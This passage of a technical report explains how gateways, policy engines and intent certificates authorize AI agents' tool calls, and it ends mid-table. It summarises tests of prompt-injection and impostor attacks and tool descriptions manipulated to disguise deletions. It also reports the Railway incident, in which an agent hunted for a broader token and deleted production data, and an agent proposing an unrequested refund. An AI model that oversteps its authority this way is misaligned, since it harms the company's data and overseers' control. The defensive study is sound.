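If Ben writes "Mia approved this", his message still carries a code made with his own key, so the gateway evaluates call A as Ben's request. The gateway runs on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for, so a misled agent cannot rewrite the rules. An overnight run has no recent message from a person, but the company can enroll a system identity with its own role for such runs.

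Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attacks adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing live agents. Each model faced each attack five times, at different settings for randomness, and was counted as attempting the attack if it made a dangerous tool call in any of the five runs. The models that completed all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. The gateway blocked every dangerous call the 15 models made. This follows almost directly from the test's design, because the caller was never an owner and the rules allowed only owners to use the dangerous tools. The result shows that the gateway's decision does not depend on the model, but it does not show that signed messages help.

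A second comparison isolates the contribution of identity. Kodathala ran nine cases from the same study against the full design and two reduced versions:

| Version | Cases blocked |
|---|---|
| Signed user identity and rules on tool arguments | 9 of 9 |
| Rules on tool arguments only | 4 of 9 |
| Delegation tokens only | 0 of 9 |

In the five cases that separate the first two versions, an impostor uses a tool that the owner also needs, such as a command line. Rules that cannot distinguish the two people must allow the tool to both or refuse it to both. Delegation tokens need a policy engine beside them, so the zero is not a fair measure of them. Kodathala modeled the reduced versions on two other systems and wrote the code for both, so the comparison supports the reasoning about impostors but gives little evidence of how those systems perform.

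Signed messages do not help when an attack arrives during the rightful user's own task. If ticket 812 contained a hidden instruction, the resulting call would still carry the identifier of Mia's genuine message. Kodathala also ran the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with two models and 20 combinations of task and attack per condition. The gateway blocked all seven calls that the models directed at the attacker's goals, but it used rules on the calls' arguments to do this, mainly a list of known payees. None of the attacks succeeded without a defense either, and the list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. With no attack present, the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models.

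The policy evaluation added at most 0.03 milliseconds, while the model took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds to respond. Deployment is a bigger concern than speed. In tests of two agent programs with their built-in command-line, file and web tools left on, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway. The gateway also holds every user's key, so it could forge a message from Mia, and its records would therefore not convince an outsider who distrusts the company.

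## What will the call do, and to what?

A model's request contains a tool name and some arguments, but no label such as "read an invoice" to describe its effect. The same tool can have very different effects depending on the arguments. Suppose the company had given the support agent a general tool, `query_billing`, that runs any command in SQL, the standard language for databases. The first command below is call A, and the other two go through the same tool.

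| Command passed to `query_billing` | Effect |
|---|---|
| `SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = 3107` | Reads one invoice |
| `SELECT * FROM invoices` | Reads every customer's invoices |
| `DELETE FROM invoices WHERE number = 3107` | Deletes the invoice |

A rule that permits `query_billing` by name permits all three. Command-line tools are harder still, because even the full text of a request may not determine what will happen. For example, `python report.py` runs whatever that file contains when the command runs.

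Many agents discover and call tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Authorization in MCP systems* (Andreasyan, 2026) compares MCP with ordinary web interfaces, where the address often identifies the record, as in `/customers/12345`, and any component the request passes through can read that address. In an MCP call, the tool name might be `get_customer`, and the customer's number appears only in the arguments. Andreasyan, who works for the policy-engine vendor Cerbos, says that checking the tool name but never the arguments is one of four common practices, but gives no figures.

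### Describing the effect of a call

To tell the three commands apart, the policy engine needs the operation, its arguments, the exact resource, the destination of any data and the number of records affected. For the two permitted calls, these are:

| Fact | Call A | Call B |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Read | Send email |
| Arguments | Invoice number | Recipient and message text |
| Exact resource | Invoice 3107, account 456 | Address on file, account 456 |
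| Destination | The model's input | The customer's mailbox |
| Records affected | One invoice | One message |

A call that only reads data still sends that data somewhere. If the company's model runs on a supplier's servers, call A sends the invoice to those servers. For call B, the policy engine can compare the recipient with the address on file, but it cannot easily tell whether the message text contains another customer's data.

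Andreasyan uses a refund tool to show how a rule can test arguments. The tool takes an amount and a ticket number, and its original code refunds whatever the caller requests. The added rule compares the amount with the employee's limit and the ticket with the one assigned to that employee. A request for 12,000 cents on ticket T-9002 fails both tests, because the limit is 5,000 cents and the assigned ticket is T-4471. The limit and the assignment come from the company's records, so the model cannot raise the limit by writing a different number. (Many small refunds would pass this test one by one, and stopping them requires a record of earlier calls.)

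Some companies also hide tools from agents that have no use for them. A model that never receives a description of the refund tool is unlikely to plan to use it, and a shorter list may help it choose better. But *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy* (Baran, 2026) points out that only a check on the call itself stops an agent that assembles its own list or contacts the server directly. Hiding also applies to whole tools, so it cannot distinguish between the three commands above.

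### Owner, tenant, classification and relation to the user

The invoice number identifies the resource, but the rule for call A tests facts about the invoice that the number does not contain. The policy engine or the enforcement point has to look them up.

| Attribute | Invoice 3107 | Who vouches for it | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Account 456 | Billing system | An employee booked the invoice to the wrong account |
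| Tenant | The company | Provider of the billing system | The lookup ignores the tenant and finds another company's account 456 |
| Data classification | Confidential | The employee or program that labeled it | Someone later pasted more sensitive data into a comment field |
| Relation to Mia | Its owner has an open ticket assigned to her | Ticketing system | The ticket is closed, but the engine uses an old copy |

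A tenant is one of several organizations that share a software service but keep their data separate. Two tenants may use the same account number, so a rule that compares only account numbers could match the wrong customer.

Data classification sorts information by the harm its disclosure could cause, typically into levels such as public, internal, confidential and restricted. It lets a company write one rule for many kinds of records, such as a rule that confidential data may be sent outside the company only to the customer it concerns. If a new record has no label, the safe choice is to treat it as confidential until someone classifies it, though this will block some harmless calls. A file that combines several records should take the strictest of their labels.

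The last row of the table needs a relationship-based rule, which follows recorded links between people and things. Ticket 812 is assigned to Mia, account 456 opened the ticket, and account 456 owns invoice 3107. The policy engine permits the read if it finds this path. If a manager reassigns the ticket to Ben, the path leads to Ben instead of Mia, so the manager has given him access to the invoice, perhaps without realizing it.

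The policy engine would deny call A if invoice 3107 belonged to another customer, with account 457. This could happen if the customer with account 456 mistyped the invoice number in the ticket. The model would make the same request, with the same tool and argument, but the policy engine would look up the owner, find that Mia has no open ticket from account 457 and return "deny". If the enforcement point had instead copied the owner from the ticket or from the model's output, the engine would have compared 456 with 456 and permitted the call.

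### From one invoice to all of them

In the next variation, the invoice belongs to account 456 again, but the read becomes an export of all invoices. The resource is now the whole table, and the number of records rises from one to perhaps 40,000. The policy engine returns "deny" because no rule lets the support agent export invoices. Even if the engine treated the export as separate reads, it would deny most of them, because those invoices belong to customers who have no open ticket with Mia.

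This works if the agent has separate tools for reading and exporting. With `query_billing`, both operations are SELECT commands, and the enforcement point has to work out the difference from the text, which can mislead:

```sql
SELECT * FROM invoices
WHERE account IN
  (SELECT account FROM tickets WHERE ticket_id = 812)
```

The command appears to request the invoices of the account that opened ticket 812, but it could return nearly the whole invoices table if the model guessed a column name wrong. Suppose the tickets table stores the account in a column named `customer_account` and has no column named `account`. Instead of reporting an error, the database interprets `account` in the inner query as the column in the invoices table. The condition then compares each invoice's account with itself, so every invoice that has an account passes. This can happen without an attacker, and a rule that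 looked for "ticket 812" in the text would permit the command.

The simplest remedy is a narrower tool. The registered support agent has `read_invoice`, which takes an invoice number and runs a query that a developer wrote and tested. The model can still supply the wrong number, but it cannot change the query's structure.

Some agents, such as those that analyze data, need to write their own queries. For broad requests like these, a policy engine can return conditions instead of a yes or no. Axiomatics, a vendor, gives the example of a user who may view records in the sales department, records she owns, and published records marked as public. For Mia, the condition would be that the invoice belongs to an account from which she has an open ticket. If the database applies this as a filter on rows, the faulty command returns only invoices of accounts 456 and 789. The filter should be part of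 the database's own access control. If software instead appended it to the text of a command containing "or", the filter might restrict only the last part, because SQL evaluates "and" before "or".

A limit on the number of records is another safeguard. For call A, the enforcement point could keep any result with more than one invoice from reaching the model. For a deletion, the database can count the affected records and undo the operation if there are too many.

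### How COAZ turns a tool call into an authorization request

Even with a narrow tool, a component has to translate `read_invoice` and its arguments into the subject, action, resource and context of an authorization request. In February, Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026) proposed in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* that the tool's author supply this translation once, so that each company doesn't have to write its own. Their profile, COAZ (short for "Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN"), adds a mapping to the description that an MCP server, the program offering the tool, already sends to agents. A gateway between the agent and the server can read the mapping and act as the enforcement point without any code specific to that tool.

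The working group adopted COAZ as an official draft in June 2026, as the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced. In July, the group split it into a general framework for any protocol and a separate binding for MCP, which Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, introduce with a short example. In the notation of that example, a mapping for `read_invoice` could look like this:

```json
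{
  "evaluation": {
    "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "$token.sub" },
    "action": { "name": "read" },
    "resource": { "type": "invoice", "id": "$params.invoice_id" },
    "context": {
      "agent": "$token.act.sub",
      "ticket": "$params.ticket_id"
    }
  }
}
```

Values that begin with a dollar sign are expressions, which the enforcement point replaces with data from the access token or from the tool's arguments. The other values are constants. For call A, the result is:

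```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "mia@company.example" },
  "action": { "name": "read" },
  "resource": { "type": "invoice", "id": "3107" },
  "context": {
    "agent": "spiffe://company.example/support/agent",
    "ticket": "812"
  }
}
```

Here Mia is the subject and the agent is part of the context, unlike in the earlier request for call A.

The enforcement point must validate the token before using any of its contents. The February draft requires the enforcement point to block the call if an expression refers to a missing argument or if the policy engine is unreachable. One tool call can also require several permission checks. To copy a file, for example, the user needs permission to read the source and to write to the destination. The mapping lists both checks, and the enforcement point releases the call only if the engine permits both.

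The engine can trust some values in the request more than others. The identities of Mia and the agent come from a signed token, and the tool's author fixed the action as "read". The model supplies the invoice number and the ticket number. A wrong invoice number does little harm, because the tool will read the same invoice that the engine checks. The ticket number is riskier if a rule depends on it, because the model could supply the number of another of Mia's open tickets, which could let it read another customer's invoice. The company should take the ticket number from Mia's handover, not from the model's arguments.

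Putting a deciding fact in the context can also be a problem, because relationship-based engines typically answer whether a subject has a given relation to a resource and may not use anything else. *AuthZEN Token Issuance* (2026), an IETF draft about the related decision of whether to issue a token, therefore does not let a decision depend on the context or on additional properties. It requires every deciding fact to be in the request's five core values, so that an engine that reads only those can still decide correctly. Under this stricter rule, the company would record the link between Mia, the ticket and the account in the engine's own data.

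### Who should write the mapping?

In March 2026, members of the working group disagreed about how much to leave to each tool's author. In *Updated COAZ proposal*, a thread on the group's mailing list, Auto De Medeiros (2026) gives the example of a tool named `get_file`. An enforcement point can check whether the user may call `get_file`, with the file's name as additional information, or whether the user may read the file `bucket/secret.txt`.

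The first question can have the same form for every tool. The second depends on the tool, but it matches permissions that the storage system probably already has, and Auto De Medeiros considers it the more natural choice. He wants a strict standard for other MCP requests, such as listing the available tools. He could also accept asking both questions for one call, the first to check whether someone may use MCP at all and the second to protect the file.

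Babeanu (2026), in the same thread, wanted the group to agree on the translation from MCP messages first. How authors advertise their mappings seemed secondary to him, and he wanted to move it to a separate MCP profile. Besozzi (2026) also favored a simple translation and advised against changing the format of MCP messages, since the MCP community would have to validate the change and support it in its software libraries. Tulshibagwale (2026) replied that COAZ doesn't change the format in a way that needs such validation. In an earlier message, he had pointed out that COAZ uses the tool's name as the action if a mapping doesn't specify one.

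For `query_billing`, that default brings back the original problem, because the action is "query_billing" whether the command reads or deletes. A standard mapping can also pass along the arguments, but then whoever writes the company's rules has to know what each one does. So the dispute is partly about who should interpret the arguments. The tool's author knows them best, but the company bears the loss if the interpretation is wrong. The July drafts combine the two positions by giving each type of MCP message a fixed default mapping that individual tools can override. The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* page still lists both documents as working group drafts, so they may change.

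### When the tool's author gets it wrong

Two examples in the February draft show how mappings can fail. The mapping for a weather tool has no context, although the draft requires one, so an enforcement point that followed the rules would reject every call to the tool, and the mapping's author would soon notice. In the mapping for a money transfer, the action is "domestic_transfer" if the currency is US dollars and "international_transfer" otherwise, so a dollar payment to a foreign bank would count as domestic. If a company had stricter rules for international transfers, the engine would apply the domestic rules to that payment without any error message.

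The draft recommends checking that a mapping is well-formed and that the arguments it refers to exist, but neither check tests whether the mapping matches what the tool does. Suppose a developer adds an optional argument, `include_related`, that makes `read_invoice` also return the invoices of affiliated customers, but leaves the mapping unchanged. The policy engine receives the same request for call A as before and permits it, while the tool returns more than one invoice. A malicious developer could do this deliberately.

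Baran, whose company Cerbos contributes to the working group, describes a partial answer in the MCP binding, which treats every declared value except the verified user identity as untrusted. A policy must not grant privileges because of an untrusted value. This helps with labels. A rule may refuse a transfer because the mapping describes it as highly sensitive, but should not permit one because the mapping describes it as ordinary. The resource identifier is harder to treat this way, because the engine needs it to look up the invoice. If the mapping supplies the wrong number, the engine will check the wrong invoice, even if the check itself works correctly.

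The company can review each mapping before it approves a tool, and include the mapping and the argument list in the hash of the agent's registered definition, so that a later change prompts another review. It can also test the tool with calls whose effects it knows. The strongest protection is a second check in the billing system, on the invoices it is about to return, because that check does not rely on the author's description. A company usually can't add such a check to an outside supplier's system, but it can write its own mapping at the gateway and ignore the supplier's.

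A supplier can also break a rule by accident. If it renames `invoice_id`, a rule that tests the old name no longer finds a value. Baran recommends denying calls with missing attributes, but notes that the rename would then cause an outage instead of silently permitting calls. He therefore advises companies to review changes to a tool's arguments as carefully as changes to a public programming interface.

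### Resources that did not exist when the company wrote the rules

A rule about owners also covers future invoices. When the billing system creates invoice 3108 for account 456, the rule for call A applies as soon as the record has an owner, whereas someone would have to add 3108 to a list of permitted invoice numbers. If the company starts to issue a new kind of resource, such as credit notes, no existing rule covers it, and the policy engine should deny access until someone writes a rule that does.

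Some new resources also give the agent new powers. Suppose an outside supplier runs an archive of old invoices, and the support agent requests a temporary key to read those of account 456. The policy engine permits the request, but the supplier returns a key that can read and delete every customer's invoices. Nothing in the request was wrong, so the engine could not have detected the problem by checking it.

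In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue that permission to acquire a resource should not include permission to use it. They prove that a monitor limited to the transaction's records cannot reliably decide whether to permit use. If two transactions have identical records but one returns a harmless key and the other a dangerous one, the monitor must give the same answer to both, and that answer will be wrong for one of them.

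They divide the process into six steps, which for the archive key would be:

1. **Propose:** the system authorizes the intended acquisition, a key for account 456.
2. **Reserve:** it sets aside whatever the acquisition will use up, such as money.
3. **Dispatch:** it sends the request to the supplier.
4. **Quarantine:** a broker, which stands between the agent and the supplier, stores the key. The agent cannot use it yet.
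5. **Resolve:** another component determines what the key can actually do, from records that the supplier has authenticated.
6. **Activate:** the system makes a new decision about these powers, taking into account everything else the agent has acquired.

In the example, the fifth step shows that the key grants the power to delete, so the system refuses to activate it. If the supplier's records are missing or ambiguous, the key stays in quarantine. Once a key is activated, the agent receives only a reference to it, and the broker checks every later use.

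Zhu and Wang's cases show why the last step must check more than one resource. An agent limited to one active helper program could enroll four free ones under four names without exceeding a spending limit. It could buy a credential and get a refund while the credential still worked. A company may also want to let an agent have access to sensitive data or the ability to publish, but not both, and a separate check on each would miss the combination.

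In tests of the design's rules, Zhu and Wang's reference version accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They also connected MCP calls to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorized request to start a container. Zhu and Wang defined these cases themselves, so the results support the claim that the design enforces its own rules, but don't show how often real suppliers return more power than an agent requested. Their safety proofs assume that every acquisition and use passes through the broker and that nobody can forge the supplier's records.

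Cloud providers already offer a narrower control for one common case. Zhu and Wang note that AWS separates permission to start a virtual machine from permission to attach a particular role to it, and that Google Cloud requires users to have permission to impersonate a service account before attaching it to a resource. An administrator can therefore decide in advance which powers a new machine may receive. The archive supplier would have to offer something similar, such as a type of key that can only ever read one account.

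## What is intent, and where can it be read from?

Suppose the company registers a new version of the support agent that can also issue refunds. Mia may refund up to 50 euros to any account that has an open ticket with her, and the agent may do the same when it works for her. She gives the agent ticket 812, and its token covers refunds as well as invoices and email. Invoice 3107 includes a late fee, and the model proposes a 40-euro goodwill refund.

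The refund passes every check described so far. The agent's build matches its registration, the refund is in the effective authority *E*, the invoice belongs to account 456, and the amount is below the limit. But the customer only asked whether the invoice was still open, and Mia only asked the agent to answer. To refuse the refund, the policy engine needs information about what the call is supposed to achieve.

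### Five meanings of "intent"

Vendors sell "intent detection" and "intent verification", but the word has no fixed meaning. Ernstberger, in *Agent Intent*, advises buyers to ask which kind of intent a product checks and what signal it measures. For ticket 812, there are at least five candidates:

| Meaning | For ticket 812 | Where a company can read it | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's stated request | "Answer the question in ticket 812" | Mia's message or button click | Mia leaves out a condition that seems obvious to her |
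| The system's interpretation | Read invoices of account 456 and email that account | Output of fixed rules or a language model | It adds an action or misses one |
| The part that policy allows | The same two actions, because the rules permit both | The policy engine's decision | The rules are too broad |
| The agent's assigned purpose | Answer customer tickets | Registration record | It is too general to judge one call |
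| The purpose inferred from behavior | Handle a billing question | Log of the agent's calls | Other purposes fit the same calls |

The first three come from Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, who call them expressed, inferred and authorized intent. They deliberately leave out what the user privately wants, since no system can observe it. Ernstberger adds the assigned purpose and the purpose inferred from behavior. (The model's own explanation of a call is another candidate, with problems of its own.)

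The agent's assigned purpose doesn't rule out the 40-euro refund, because support staff often settle tickets with one. Its behavior doesn't help much either. If Mia had asked for a refund, the agent would also have read the invoice and then proposed the payment, so only her request distinguishes that case from this one.

How Mia makes the request determines how much interpretation it needs. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* contrasts button clicks and menu selections, which clearly record what a user wants, with the free text, documents and recordings that agents accept. If Mia clicks a button labeled "Answer ticket", the support software can attach the purpose `answer_ticket` without interpreting any language. If she types "please sort out 812", it is unclear whether that includes a refund.

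Ticket 812 cannot replace Mia's request. *The Mission Model* points out that a ticket reference does not limit or revoke authority, because ticket trackers exist to coordinate people. The customer also wrote the ticket's text, so even a demand for a refund would show what the customer wants, not what Mia has approved.

### Why "clean up my folders" is not enough

Suppose an employee tells an agent to "clean up my folders", and one folder contains a two-year-old draft of a contract. At least four readings fit the words:

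| Reading | What happens to the old draft |
|---|---|
| Delete files that nobody has opened for a year | It is gone |
| Move old files to an archive | It is in the archive |
| Sort files into a folder for each project | It is in a project folder |
| Delete duplicates | It stays, unless there is another copy |

These readings conflict because the agent cannot both delete the draft and archive it. The employee is allowed to delete, move and sort their own files, so permissions do not settle the choice. The agent may delete the draft without malice or a hidden instruction, and the employee may discover a week later that it is missing.

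Ernstberger makes the same point with "clean up this repository", which could mean removing generated files, deleting unused code or reorganizing the project. He cites a 2023 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which human judges accepted only 32% of the readings that a language model proposed for ambiguous sentences. Models have improved since then, so the figure is probably out of date. But even a better model can only guess at a choice the employee never expressed, using context such as how the employee has organized other folders.

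The agent can ask, or it can split the task. Zhu and Wang recommend letting the agent search first and show the user what it found, then giving it permission to delete only after the user has confirmed specific files. The employee would then see the contract draft on a list before the agent could delete it.

### From a request to an intent certificate

Zhu and Wang turn a request into limits that a policy engine can test. They store these limits in an intent certificate, a short-lived record on the server. Unlike SPIFFE's certificates, it doesn't prove anyone's identity. For ticket 812, the process would be:

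1. **Trusted request.** The gateway takes Mia's authenticated message and reliable facts about it, such as the account that the ticketing system lists for the ticket. It excludes the ticket's text, attachments, tool results and earlier model output. The model may use these to plan, but they cannot add to its authority.
2. **Certificate.** Fixed rules, a language model or a combination of both classify the request and set limits on resources and effects.
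3. **Filtered tool list.** The gateway starts with the tools that the agent's ordinary permissions allow and removes those that the certificate does not cover. The model never sees the refund tool.
4. **Consistency check.** When the model proposes a call, the gateway compares the tool, its arguments and its estimated effect with the certificate.
5. **Execution or review.** The gateway executes the call, refuses it, asks the user to clarify, or holds it for review.

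The certificate could look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "intent_01",
  "requestHash": "sha256:7c1e...90d2",
  "subjectBinding": { "actorId": "mia", "appId": "support-agent" },
  "intentClasses": ["read", "reply"],
  "deniedIntentClasses": ["create", "update", "delete", "export"],
  "resourceBounds": { "account": "456" },
  "effectBounds": { "maxRecords": 5, "recipient": "address_on_file" },
  "confidence": 0.93,
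  "maxRoutingOutcome": "execute",
  "expiresAt": "2026-10-07T10:15:00Z"
}
```

The resource limit includes account 456 but not invoice 3107, because the invoice number appears only in the customer's text. The class "reply" is added to Zhu and Wang's basic list, where sending something falls into classes that require review. Without this added class, a person would have to approve every answer to a customer.

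The consistency check accepts a call only if the certificate allows its class of action and does not also prohibit it, and the call's resources and estimated effect are within the limits. The check therefore catches wrong arguments to a permitted tool, such as a `read_invoice` call for an invoice of account 789 when that account is outside the limits.

A consistent call may not run immediately. If the classifier's confidence is low, the gateway asks Mia what she means. For a risky action, the gateway can store a draft, calculate the consequences in advance, or require confirmation. The certificate expires after a set time, and Zhu and Wang also propose ending it after a certain number of exchanges or once the requested action is complete. These limits prevent a longer conversation from continuing to use authority from its first message.

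### The same refund under two requests

Now keep the agent, Mia's permissions, the token and the 40-euro refund the same, and change only what Mia asked for:

| Mia's request | Actions in the certificate | Decision on the refund |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer the question in ticket 812" | Read invoices and reply, account 456 | Deny |
| "Refund account 456 the 40-euro late fee and let them know" | Read invoices, refund up to 40 euros and reply, account 456 | Permit |

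If Mia asks only for an answer, the refund tool is left off the model's list of tools, and the consistency check blocks the refund if the model requests it anyway. The same call passes if she asks for the refund. A refund of 45 euros would still fail, even though her own limit is 50.

### Narrower than the permissions, but not always as narrow as the request

The certificate adds another set to the intersection rule. Let *C* be the set of actions that the certificate allows. The agent may then take only the actions in

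*E* ∩ *C*

For the agent with the refund tool, *E* contains reading invoices, sending email and issuing refunds for accounts 456 and 789. The certificate for answering ticket 812 gives *C* = {read 456, email 456}, so only these two actions remain. The certificate removes refunds and account 789, which the identities and the scope could not exclude.

As with delegation, the intersection can only remove actions from *E*. If an attacker tricked the classifier into issuing a certificate for deleting every invoice, the agent still could not delete one, because *E* contains no deletions. This is why a company can use an unreliable classifier here. If a certificate could add permissions, anyone able to mislead the classifier could grant them to the agent.

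But an action can be within *E* and still go beyond the request. Let *R* be the set of actions that Mia asked for. If she types "please sort out 812" and means only that the agent should reply, *R* contains no refund. The classifier may still include refunds, in which case *E* ∩ *C* contains "refund 456" and the gateway would permit the 40-euro refund without breaking any rule.

Zhu and Wang need three further assumptions to guarantee that every executed action is in *R*. The certificate must allow nothing beyond the request, the estimated effect of a call must cover its real effect, and every call must pass through the gateway. The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy, because a high confidence score does not make an interpretation correct. A certificate can also be too narrow. If it left out the reply, the agent could read the invoice but not answer the customer.

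### What the evaluations found

Zhu and Wang built a prototype on OpenPort, a gateway they had developed earlier with three colleagues. OpenPort already checks ordinary permissions and can turn a proposed change into a draft for a person to approve. Both list the company Accentrust and a university as affiliations. They wrote the test tasks and the correct answers themselves.

One evaluation used 176 synthetic tasks, of which 102 were harmless and 74 involved an attack, a mismatched call or an ambiguous request. A fixed program proposed the calls, so the test did not depend on a language model. In the main comparison, the certificates contained the correct limits from the start.

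| Outcome | OpenPort alone | With correct certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed an unneeded high-risk tool or accepted a mismatched call, of 74 | 74 | 0 |
| Executed an unsafe action, of 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Completed a harmless task directly, of 102 | 44 | 44 |
| Left a harmless task as a draft or for other review, of 102 | 58 | 44 |
| Answered a harmless task with a question, of 102 | 0 | 14 |

The drop from 74 to 0 follows largely from how Zhu and Wang count failures. A visible tool was enough to count as one, and OpenPort alone does not filter tools by request. There were no unsafe executions in either case. The result shows that the prototype enforces a correct certificate, but not that a system can produce one.

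In the other evaluation, language models wrote the certificates and proposed the calls. Zhu and Wang ran 34 tasks three times with each of three open-weight models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B), 306 trials in total. In the 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the system executed no unsafe actions but accepted 40 unsafe ones as drafts.

In 24 of these 40 cases, the model proposed a larger amount than the user requested, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to catch it. In the other 16, a manipulated tool description led to a creation request that disguised a deletion. Zhu and Wang count the drafts as accepted authority even though nobody executed them. A draft stays in the system, takes up a reviewer's time and may mislead them into approving it. Mia might well approve a 40-euro refund if it appeared in her queue with a plausible reason.

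In the 108 harmless trials, the system completed no task without review, and 36 ended as drafts. In 67 others, the model produced a malformed call, so much of the failure to complete tasks came from the models' poor use of the tools rather than from refusals by the certificate check. The slowest 5% of trials took at least 10 to 50 seconds, depending on the model.

In a separate test of 55 requests, the three models identified the type of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact resource limits in only 18% to 58%. A model may therefore correctly identify Mia's request as a refund but get the 40-euro limit wrong. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

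According to a recalculation from the recorded trials, stricter rules for checking the certificates' limits would have removed all 40 unsafe drafts but also reduced the harmless ones from 36 to 15. Zhu and Wang wrote these rules after looking at the failures, so the rules may work less well on new cases.

The trials did not include a run with OpenPort alone, so it is impossible to tell how much the certificates contributed. There may have been no unsafe executions because OpenPort turns changes into drafts, as was the case in the 176-task evaluation. The trials are better evidence that model-written limits are weak than that certificates help.

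### Purposes attached to data and missions approved in advance

In older work on purpose-based access control, as Zhu and Wang describe it, an organization labels data with allowed and prohibited purposes, and a database can then restrict roles or rewrite queries based on those labels. The label on a customer's email address might allow "billing" and "support" but prohibit "marketing". The label applies to every request, so it would stop a marketing agent from using an address that it can technically read.

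If the model could declare the purpose of a query, the label would stop only agents that declared a prohibited purpose. The labels also govern the use of data, so they would not stop the 40-euro refund unless the company wrote a separate payment rule. An intent certificate limits the agent's calls, but it does not establish that every later use of the invoice data serves a permitted purpose.

McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, starts with a task that a person approves before the agent obtains any tokens. His individual draft from July calls this approved task a mission. It would work as follows for ticket 812:

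1. The agent's software submits a structured description of the task, with a goal, target resources and constraints.
2. The authorization server works out which permissions the task needs, here reading account 456's invoices and emailing that account.
3. Mia, or another person whom the company makes responsible, approves these permissions.
4. The server records the mission and computes a hash of the task and another of the permissions, so that later changes are detectable.
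5. Every token for the task carries the approved permissions, or a subset, and a reference to the mission.
6. If Mia revokes the mission or it expires, the server stops issuing tokens for it.

Under this draft, a person confirms the interpretation, whereas Zhu and Wang's gateway can act on it without asking. If Mia approves only reading and replying, no token under the mission can authorize a refund. But her approval is only as reliable as her understanding of what she approves, and the draft does not specify how implementations should turn a task into permissions. Revocation does not undo completed actions, and a token the agent already holds may work until it expires.

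The mission suits long tasks that need several tokens. McGuinness considers it unnecessary overhead for a single request, so a company might use it for a month-long review of unpaid invoices but not for ticket 812. The draft explicitly excludes verifying whether each action serves the mission's purpose, so a policy engine would have to check individual calls separately.

Other proposals record a task before the agent acts. *AAuth-Mission* (2026), an exploratory draft, borrows from the military practice of giving a unit an objective and constraints and letting it choose the steps. *Intent Token* (Williams, 2026) proposes a signed statement of the action a user permits. The signature protects the statement from changes, but someone still has to derive the right statement from the user's words.

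### Should a policy engine judge intent at all?

Ernstberger objects to intent verification because even extensive observation of a user can leave several incompatible readings of what they want, in which case a check against the "true" intent would rest on a guess. He wants the policy engine to judge whether an action is safe to execute, not whether it is the right way to do the task. Safety depends on facts the engine can observe, such as the sensitivity of the resource, the destination of the data and earlier refusals. His company sells safety checks of this kind, but his argument does not depend on that.

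Ernstberger describes an incident at Railway, a cloud hosting service. An agent was working in a test environment when its credentials failed. It searched for another token, found one with broad authority, and deleted a volume of production data. An intent certificate for the test environment could have blocked this, but so could a rule requiring approval for every deletion of production data. The rule is easier to write and works regardless of what the user meant, so his objection is persuasive for the most destructive actions.

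The argument is less persuasive for the 40-euro refund. The amount is small, the recipient is the right customer, and no hidden instruction is involved. A rule based on safety alone would either permit the refund or require approval for all refunds, including those Mia explicitly requested. Only her request distinguishes a wanted refund from an unwanted one. The company can observe that request as a message or a click, though it cannot observe what she meant if the message is ambiguous.

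The disagreement is therefore mostly about free text. Ernstberger accepts that an assigned purpose can become policy and lists the current task among the facts the policy engine should consider. Zhu and Wang keep the ordinary permissions as an upper limit and do not trust the classifier. In their presentation *From Scopes To Intent*, Hingnikar and Aguiar, who work at the identity company Okta, agree that inferring intent is not a solved problem. They quote McGuinness's advice to start with containment, meaning limits on what an agent can reach, when nobody knows in advance how the agent will carry out a task.

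A company can avoid much of the problem by offering fixed choices for common tasks, such as one button for answering a ticket and another for issuing a refund. Each button leads to a certificate that a developer wrote and tested, so no classifier has to infer a limit of 40 euros from a sentence. Free text is still useful for unusual tasks, where the agent can ask before doing anything the user might not have meant.

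### NIST's question about intent

In February 2026, NIST asked for comments on a possible project about agent identity and authorization. The concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), includes the question "How might an agent convey the intent of its actions?" and another about how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way.

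The wording makes the agent the source of the information. For the refund, the support agent could truthfully say that it wants to compensate the customer for a late fee, but this would not show that Mia had asked for it. A tamper-proof log would prove that nobody had altered the statement, but not that it was true or that the user agreed. The paper also proposes tracking where user prompts and other input came from, which is closer to what the policy engine needs.

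The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a conference session by one of its authors. NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the comments in an online resource hub and accepts further feedback on a rolling basis, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* explains. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".)

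NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on topics from the comments, concentrates on familiar weaknesses such as shared credentials, overly broad access and too many approval requests. It proposes no method for conveying intent. Its closest idea is an approved "flight plan" for an agent's actions, which a person would review before the agent starts, as they would a mission.

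## Does the model's reasoning show why it acts?

NIST's question assumes that an agent can convey its intent. Many current models work through a task in writing before they request a tool call, and this text seems to convey their intent. Researchers call it the model's reasoning or chain of thought. Before the 40-euro refund that Mia never requested, it might contain the sentence "The customer only wants to know whether the invoice is open, but refunding the late fee would settle the matter." A check that found this sentence could stop the refund even if the company had no intent certificate to compare it with.

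If the company also lets calls through because the reasoning looks sensible, it needs the text to be much more complete, because the check then relies on the text not leaving out a reason to block the call.

### Three texts that can accompany a call

People use "reasoning" for three different texts, and they can differ for the same call:

| Text | Where it comes from | What it might contain for the refund |
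|---|---|---|
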